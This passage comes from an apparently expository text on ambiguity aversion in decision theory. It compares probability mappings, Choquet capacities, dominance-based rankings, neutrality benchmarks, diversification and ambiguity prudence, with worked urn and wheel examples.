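Most of the rules discussed so far assign a distribution to every act, so we can check whether they satisfy the monotonicity, continuity and rescaling conditions, and whether a single probability measure over the states could produce the same distributions.

| Mapping | Monotonicity | Continuity | Rescaling | Comes from one probability |
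|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single, countably additive probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of several models' probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous distortion of one probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the distorted values are additive |
| Continuous capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the capacity is additive |
| Lowest payoff, for certain | Yes | Not with infinitely many states | Yes | No |
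| First-order infimum over finitely many models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the models agree |
| Average of several models' quantiles | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the models agree |
| Second-order infimum over finitely many models | No | Yes | No | Only if the models agree |

Bommier's rule for combining lotteries and source theory's separate curve for each source both amount to using a capacity, so they belong in the fourth row if that capacity is continuous. Maxmin expected utility and the smooth ambiguity model are not in the table because they value an act under each probability model first and never assign it a distribution.

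The mapping in the last row fails monotonicity because raising an act's worst payoff can lower the best outcome in the distribution assigned to it. Suppose one model gives states 1 and 2 a chance of 1/2 each, another is certain of state 3, and an act pays $0, $4 and $1.50 in the three states. The act then induces an even chance of $0 or $4 under the first model and a sure $1.50 under the second. The best distribution that both second-order dominate is an even chance of $0 or $3. If the payoff in state 1 rises to $1, that distribution becomes an even chance of $1 or $2. The best outcome falls because the second model limits the mean to $1.50. A person who likes risk may therefore reject the higher payoff in state 1, although nobody who respects second-order dominance would.

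### Ranking mappings by dominance

Van Oosten and Wang use first-order dominance to compare mappings as well as distributions. Mapping A is *more ambiguity averse* than mapping B if, for every act, B's distribution dominates A's.

For Choquet mappings, this means having a capacity that is no higher for any event. The capacity is then no higher for the event that an act pays more than x, for any x, so the survival function is no higher anywhere. Conversely, a bet on an event wins with a probability equal to the event's capacity, so if dominance holds for all bets, the capacity is no higher for any event.

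The urn's capacity, which assigns 0.25 to blue and 0.28 to yellow, reflects more ambiguity aversion than a probability of 1/3 for each colour. For example, act H pays $6 on blue and $3 on yellow. Its chance of paying more than $3 is 0.25 under the capacity and 1/3 under the probability, while its chance of paying something is 2/3 under both. Many pairs of capacities can't be ranked by ambiguity aversion. Someone who assigns 0.20 to blue and 0.32 to yellow, for instance, is more averse than someone with the urn's capacity when betting on blue but less averse when betting on yellow.

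Choices between bets reveal the ranking. Consider two people who each compare a bet on a wheel event with a bet on an urn event that has the same prize. Van Oosten and Wang show that the second person weakly prefers the wheel bet whenever the first does exactly when the second person's matching probabilities are no higher than the first's for any event. This result allows the two people to have quite different attitudes to risk.

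Comparing people by their choices between whole acts is harder. One way is to require that whenever the first person likes a wheel act at least as much as some other act, the second does too, and likewise for strict preference. Because the other act may also depend only on the wheel, this requirement forces both people to rank known risks the same way. Van Oosten and Wang prove that it holds exactly when the two people have the same certainty equivalents for known risks and the second is more ambiguity averse.

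An example shows why the certainty equivalents matter. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and has square-root utility values the $6 bet on blue at $0.67, so they prefer a sure $1. Someone with the urn's capacity and linear utility is more ambiguity averse, but values the bet at $1.50 and prefers it to the sure $1.

Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, compares whole acts in this way, but acknowledges that his definition only partly separates ambiguity attitude from risk attitude. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, need no wheel because they compare acts only with sure amounts. On its own, this comparison would confuse the two attitudes even more. If two people both give each colour in an urn a chance of 1/2, but one has linear utility and the other square-root utility, the second prefers the sure amount whenever the first does,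 purely because they dislike risk.

Ghirardato and Marinacci therefore compare only people with the same utility function u, and propose using bets to check this. A person always bets on the same event, and we look for cuts in the losing prize that exactly offset a given improvement in the winning prize. If cuts from $5 to $3 and from $2 to $1 both offset the same improvement, then u(5) − u(3) equals u(2) − u(1), whatever weight the person gives the event. Two people who agree on which cuts are equivalent have the same utility function, apart from its unit and zero point.

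### Where bets do not reveal the whole attitude

Matching probabilities determine a Choquet mapping completely, but they leave out part of the attitude of someone who uses maxmin expected utility. Ghirardato and Marinacci give an example with three models. The last column gives the mean of an act that pays $0, $1 and $2 in the three states.

| Model | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Mean of the act |
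|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | $1.00 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1.00 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $0.50 |

Suppose person A considers all three models and person B considers only the first two. They value every bet the same, because the third model never gives an event a lower probability than both of the others do. But with linear utility, A values the act at $0.50 and B values it at $1. Ghirardato and Marinacci prove that, for maxmin preferences with the same utility function, one person is more ambiguity averse than another exactly when the first person's set of models contains the second's (each set includes all mixtures of its members).

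Comparisons are also harder if the weight of an event depends on the stakes, which the rescaling condition rules out. In the theory in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026), event weights vary with the act's certainty equivalent. One person could then be more ambiguity averse than another for small bets and less so for large ones, so neither would be more ambiguity averse overall.

### Two benchmarks for neutrality

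We need a neutral benchmark to call someone ambiguity averse outright. For risk, economists use a person who ranks acts by expected value. That person is risk neutral, and anyone more risk averse than them is risk averse.

Epstein treats probabilistically sophisticated preferences as ambiguity neutral, so Ellsberg's choices count as evidence of ambiguity aversion but Allais's do not. Ghirardato and Marinacci treat only subjective expected utility preferences as neutral.

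They defend this choice with the example of an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Suppose a person with linear utility will pay at most 25 cents for a $1 bet on either colour. The person might believe that each colour has a probability of 1/2 and square it to get a weight of 1/4, which would make them neutral to ambiguity by Epstein's benchmark. But the low price may also come at least partly from not knowing what is in the urn.

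The expected-utility benchmark has the opposite problem. Someone who squares all known probabilities pays 25 cents to bet on a fair coin, and counts as ambiguity averse although nothing is ambiguous. Ghirardato and Marinacci accept this result because they find ambiguity the most compelling reason to depart from expected utility. They add that readers who disagree may prefer a name such as "chance aversion".

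The two sides also disagree about a capacity for the three-colour urn. In the colours used here, Epstein gives red 1/12, blue and yellow 1/6 each, "blue or yellow" 1/3, and the other two pairs 1/2 each. Someone with this capacity would rather bet on blue than on red, and on "red or blue" than on "blue or yellow". These choices are the reverse of the typical ones, yet the capacity is supermodular, which is Schmeidler's criterion for ambiguity aversion. Epstein concludes that supermodularity does not imply ambiguity aversion.

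Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that the values of red and "blue or yellow" sum to only 5/12, so this person does not treat red as unambiguous. If the two values did sum to 1, the reversed choices would be impossible for anyone whose capacity ν has a non-empty core. A measure P in the core would have to match ν on both events, so we would have P(yellow) ≥ ν(yellow) > ν(red) = P(red). But we would also have P(red or blue) ≥ ν(red or blue) > ν(blue or yellow) = P(blue or yellow), which implies P(red) > P(yellow), contradicting the first inequality.

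### How known probabilities settle the choice

Ghirardato and Marinacci describe how to use a wheel with known odds to find out why someone pays only 25 cents for a bet on red. We find a wheel event that the person is as willing to bet on as red, then check whether they are also indifferent between betting on black and betting against that wheel event.

If each colour matches a known chance of 1/2, the low price reflects only the person's attitude to known risk. If each colour matches a known chance of 1/4, the low price comes from ambiguity alone. Both attitudes may also contribute, as when someone who raises known probabilities to the power 1.5 has a matching probability of about 0.40 for each colour. Ghirardato and Marinacci still prefer a definition that does not need a wheel, because many problems, including Ellsberg's own, lack a rich set of events with known probabilities.

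Van Oosten and Wang illustrate the need for a wheel with a model that fits two different motives. A person starts from a reference measure Q and values an act at the lowest value, over all measures P, of

E_P[X] + βH(P|Q).

H is the relative entropy, which measures how far P departs from Q, and β sets the penalty for departing. This criterion ranks acts the same way as expected utility under Q with the utility function −exp(−x/β).

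If Q gives an event a chance of 1/2 and β is 5, a $10 bet on the event is worth $2.83. One person may value money linearly but distrust Q. Their lowest value for the bet comes from a measure that gives the event a 12% chance, with an expected payoff of $1.19 plus a penalty of $1.64. Another person may trust Q but dislike risk. The two make the same choices between acts on these states, but the first would pay $5 for a known even chance of $10, while the second would pay only $2.83.

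With a wheel available, Van Oosten and Wang call a person *ambiguity neutral* if adding the same non-overlapping event to two bets never changes which one the person prefers. Given the usual regularity axioms, this holds exactly when the person's matching probabilities form a probability measure.

This definition reconciles the two benchmarks. Among people who apply rank-dependent utility after a Choquet mapping, the neutral ones are those who respect first-order dominance under some probability measure, in line with Epstein's benchmark. If they also maximise expected utility on the wheel, they are subjective expected-utility maximisers, as Ghirardato and Marinacci require.

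A person is *ambiguity averse* if they are more ambiguity averse than someone who is ambiguity neutral. By the ranking of capacities, this means that some probability measure gives every event at least its matching probability, so the core is non-empty. The person with the urn's capacity is ambiguity averse, because a probability of 1/3 for each colour is in the core, but the person who assigns 0.4 to blue, 0.4 to yellow and 1/3 to red is not.

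Ghirardato and Marinacci derive the same criterion for Choquet expected utility but apply it to the weights that determine what a person will pay for bets. These weights include any distortion of known odds, which matching probabilities remove. So someone who squares every probability has weights with a non-empty core but additive matching probabilities.

A person is *ambiguity seeking* if some probability measure gives every event at most its matching probability. Some people are neither ambiguity averse nor ambiguity seeking. In the Dutch survey of bets on the stock market, the average matching probabilities summed to 1.28 for the three single events and to 1.50 for the three pairs. Aversion requires the sum for the single events to be at most 1, and seeking requires the sum for the pairs to be at least 2. The average respondent therefore fits neither definition, even though the survey's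 aversion index was positive.

### Diversifying when the odds are known

Someone who likes to diversify finds a mixture of two equally good acts at least as good as either of them. The mixture here is a portfolio, such as half of one bet and half of another, so its payment in each state is an average of the two acts' payments in that state.

Van Oosten and Wang prove that a person likes to diversify among wheel acts exactly when the person respects second-order dominance and likes mixtures of comonotonic acts. To see why these conditions are enough, take two equally good acts and rearrange their payoffs so that they rise and fall together, without changing either distribution. The rearranged acts cannot hedge each other, so mixing them averages their quantiles. Because the person likes comonotonic mixtures, this rearranged mixture is at least as good as either act. A mixture of the original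 acts has the same mean but may offset losses on one act with gains on the other, so it second-order dominates the rearranged mixture.

For instance, a mixture of half a $10 bet on heads and half a $10 bet on tails pays $5 for certain. If we rearrange the bets so that both pay on heads, the mixture pays $0 or $10 with equal probability.

Eddie Dekel showed in 1989 that respecting second-order dominance is not enough on its own. Suppose a person with linear utility values each gamble using two weighting curves and keeps the higher value. One curve is p². The other is p/2 up to p = 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both curves are convex, so this person respects second-order dominance. In the table, the event that pays $18 lies inside the event that pays $4, so the gambles are comonotonic.

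| Gamble | Value under p² | Value under the other curve | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 with probability 1/4 | $1.13 | $2.25 | $2.25 |
| $4 with probability 3/4 | $2.25 | $1.50 | $2.25 |
| Half of each | $1.69 | $1.88 | $1.88 |

Each gamble has a high value under a different curve, and the mixture has a middling value under both. Rank-dependent utility avoids this problem because it is consistent with second-order dominance only if the utility function is concave, and a maximiser with concave utility always likes comonotonic mixtures.

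### Diversifying when the odds are unknown

A preference for mixing comonotonic acts extends from bets on the wheel to ambiguous acts, because a Choquet mapping adds the quantiles of comonotonic acts whether or not their odds are known. A general preference for diversification may not extend to ambiguous acts.

Suppose a person values money linearly, squares known probabilities, and has a matching probability of 0.84 for each colour in an urn of white and black balls. A $1 bet on either colour is then worth 0.84², or about $0.71. Holding half of each bet pays $0.50 for certain, so the person prefers either bet to the mixture. On the wheel, however, the same person prefers to diversify, because $1 bets on heads and on tails are worth 0.5², or $0.25, each, while half of each is worth $0.50.

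Van Oosten and Wang construct a capacity that produces these numbers without changing known probabilities. The construction starts with an ordinary probability measure under which white has a chance of 1/2 and the urn and the wheel are independent. To find the value of an event, we take its chance if the ball is white and its chance if the ball is black, raise both to the fourth power, average them, and take the fourth root. A wheel event with a chance of p has that chance in both cases, so its value is p. The event "white" has chances of 1 and 0, so its value is the fourth root of 1/2, or about 0.84.

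The two matching probabilities sum to 1.68, so this person likes the ambiguity that the mixture would remove. But an ambiguity-seeking person may also like to diversify. For people who combine a capacity ν with rank-dependent utility, ambiguity attitude depends only on ν. Van Oosten and Wang show that a general taste for diversification in these people requires concave utility and a supermodular w(ν), where w is the function that weights known probabilities.

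The ambiguity-seeking person in Dean and Ortoleva's example has matching probabilities of 0.63 for both colours. With linear utility, this person values a $1 bet on each colour at $0.40 and so prefers a mixture worth $0.50. A preference for hedging therefore does not prove ambiguity aversion in someone who also distorts known odds.

### Concave mappings

Van Oosten and Wang look for a condition on the mapping under which a taste for diversification carries over. They call a mapping *concave* if the distribution of any mixture of acts second-order dominates the quantile average of its components. They use the same comparison to classify capacities. With the three-colour urn's capacity, half of a $6 bet on blue and half of a $6 bet on yellow together pay $3 with probability 2/3, a mean of $2. Averaging the quantiles of the two bets gives $6 with probability 0.25 and $3 with probability 0.03,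 a mean of $1.59.

If the mapping is concave, anyone who likes to diversify among known risks also likes to diversify among all acts. The argument is the same as before, except that concavity replaces the comparison between the original and the rearranged mixture.

As that classification implies, a Choquet mapping is concave exactly when its capacity is supermodular. To prove that concavity implies supermodularity, take two events A and B. Half of a $1 bet on A plus half of a $1 bet on B pays the same in every state as half of a $1 bet on "A or B" plus half of a $1 bet on "A and B". The second pair of bets is comonotonic, so the mean of the mixture is half the sum of the capacities of "A or B" and "A and B". Concavity requires this mean to be at least half the sum of the capacities of A and B, so the capacity is supermodular.

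For the other direction, if the capacity is supermodular, its core contains a measure under which the mixture's distribution equals its Choquet distribution. Under that measure, the mixture second-order dominates the quantile average of its components. Each component's distribution under the measure first-order dominates that component's Choquet distribution, so the mixture also second-order dominates the quantile average of the components' Choquet distributions.

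A concave Choquet mapping is therefore ambiguity averse, because every continuous supermodular capacity has a non-empty core. The converse fails. Ghirardato and Marinacci give an urn capacity with 1/3 for red, 7/24 each for blue and yellow, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/2 for the other pairs. It produces Ellsberg's choices, and its core contains the measure that gives each colour 1/3. But the values for red and blue sum to 0.625, more than the 0.5 for "red or blue", so the capacity is not supermodular.

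This ambiguity-averse person sometimes dislikes diversification. With linear utility, an $8 bet on blue and a $7 bet on red are worth $2.33 each. Half of each pays $4 on blue and $3.50 on red, and is worth only $1.90. Mixing replaces a bet with known odds with one that depends heavily on "red or blue", an ambiguous event that the person values cautiously. Ghirardato and Marinacci conclude that Schmeidler's criterion requires more than ambiguity aversion.

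Outside the Choquet family, a mapping can be concave without being ambiguity averse. Van Oosten and Wang's example averages the quantiles under two models. It is concave because the mapping for each model is concave and averaging preserves the inequalities. It is not ambiguity averse, as a bet on blue shows. If the models give blue a chance of 1/6 and 1/2, then under the mapping a $6 bet on blue has a 1/2 chance of paying more than $0, and a $6 bet against blue has a 5/6 chance. A measure that gave both bets a dominating distribution would have to assign at least 1/2 to blue and at least 5/6 to its complement, which is impossible because the two would sum to more than 1.

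The mapping is not ambiguity seeking either. The averaged chances of receiving the full $6 are 1/6 and 1/2, and no measure can stay within both limits because they sum to less than 1. Someone with linear utility who uses this mapping behaves as if blue had a chance of 1/3. First-order dominance is a demanding way to classify mappings because it requires agreement across all attitudes to risk.

The first-order infimum has the opposite combination of properties. It is always ambiguity averse, because every model in the set gives a distribution that dominates it. But it need not be concave, as the pair of bets on the four-colour urn showed.

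### Prudence towards ambiguity

Economists also study attitudes to risk other than risk aversion. The best known is *prudence*, which Miles Kimball linked in 1990 to saving more when future income is uncertain. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024) defines prudence as respect for third-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another in this sense if it is at least as good for every expected-utility maximiser whose utility is increasing and concave and has a third derivative that is never negative.

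Aygün, Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes*, define similar attitudes to ambiguity without using probabilities, assuming that the person regards the states as interchangeable. An ambiguity-averse person in their sense would rather lose utility in a state where they are well off than lose the same amount in a state where they are badly off. In Choquet expected utility, this is equivalent to supermodularity, which is stronger than having a non-empty core.

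*Ambiguity prudence* applies the same idea twice. A prudent person prefers a gain in the worst state and an equal loss in the middle state to a gain in the middle state and a loss in the best one. Suppose there are three states, each with a capacity of 0.2. The table compares two possible capacities for pairs of states. The last two columns give the value of each change per unit of utility gained and lost, for changes too small to alter the order of the states.

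| Capacity of each pair | Weight of best state | Weight of middle state | Weight of worst state | Gain in worst, loss in middle | Gain in middle, loss in best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Both capacities are supermodular, but only the first makes the person prudent. Aygün and colleagues show that prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative of the capacity. With three states, this derivative is the value of all three together, minus the values of the pairs, plus the values of the single states. It is 0.10 for the first capacity and −0.05 for the second. If the three states are interchangeable and the capacity consists of matching probabilities, the derivative equals the insensitivity index, 1 − 3(m₂ − m₁), so a prudent person is someone whose matching probabilities respond too little to likelihood.

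In the smooth ambiguity model, ambiguity prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative of φ, so the square-root φ in the earlier examples makes a person ambiguity prudent as well as ambiguity averse. In 2017, Aurélien Baillon defined these attitudes differently, by extending a method designed for expected utility. Aygün and colleagues point out that his definition of ambiguity aversion is not equivalent to supermodularity in Choquet expected utility.

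They apply their own definition to insurance. If the size of a possible loss is ambiguous, an ambiguity-prudent person demands more insurance than if they knew exactly how large the loss would be.
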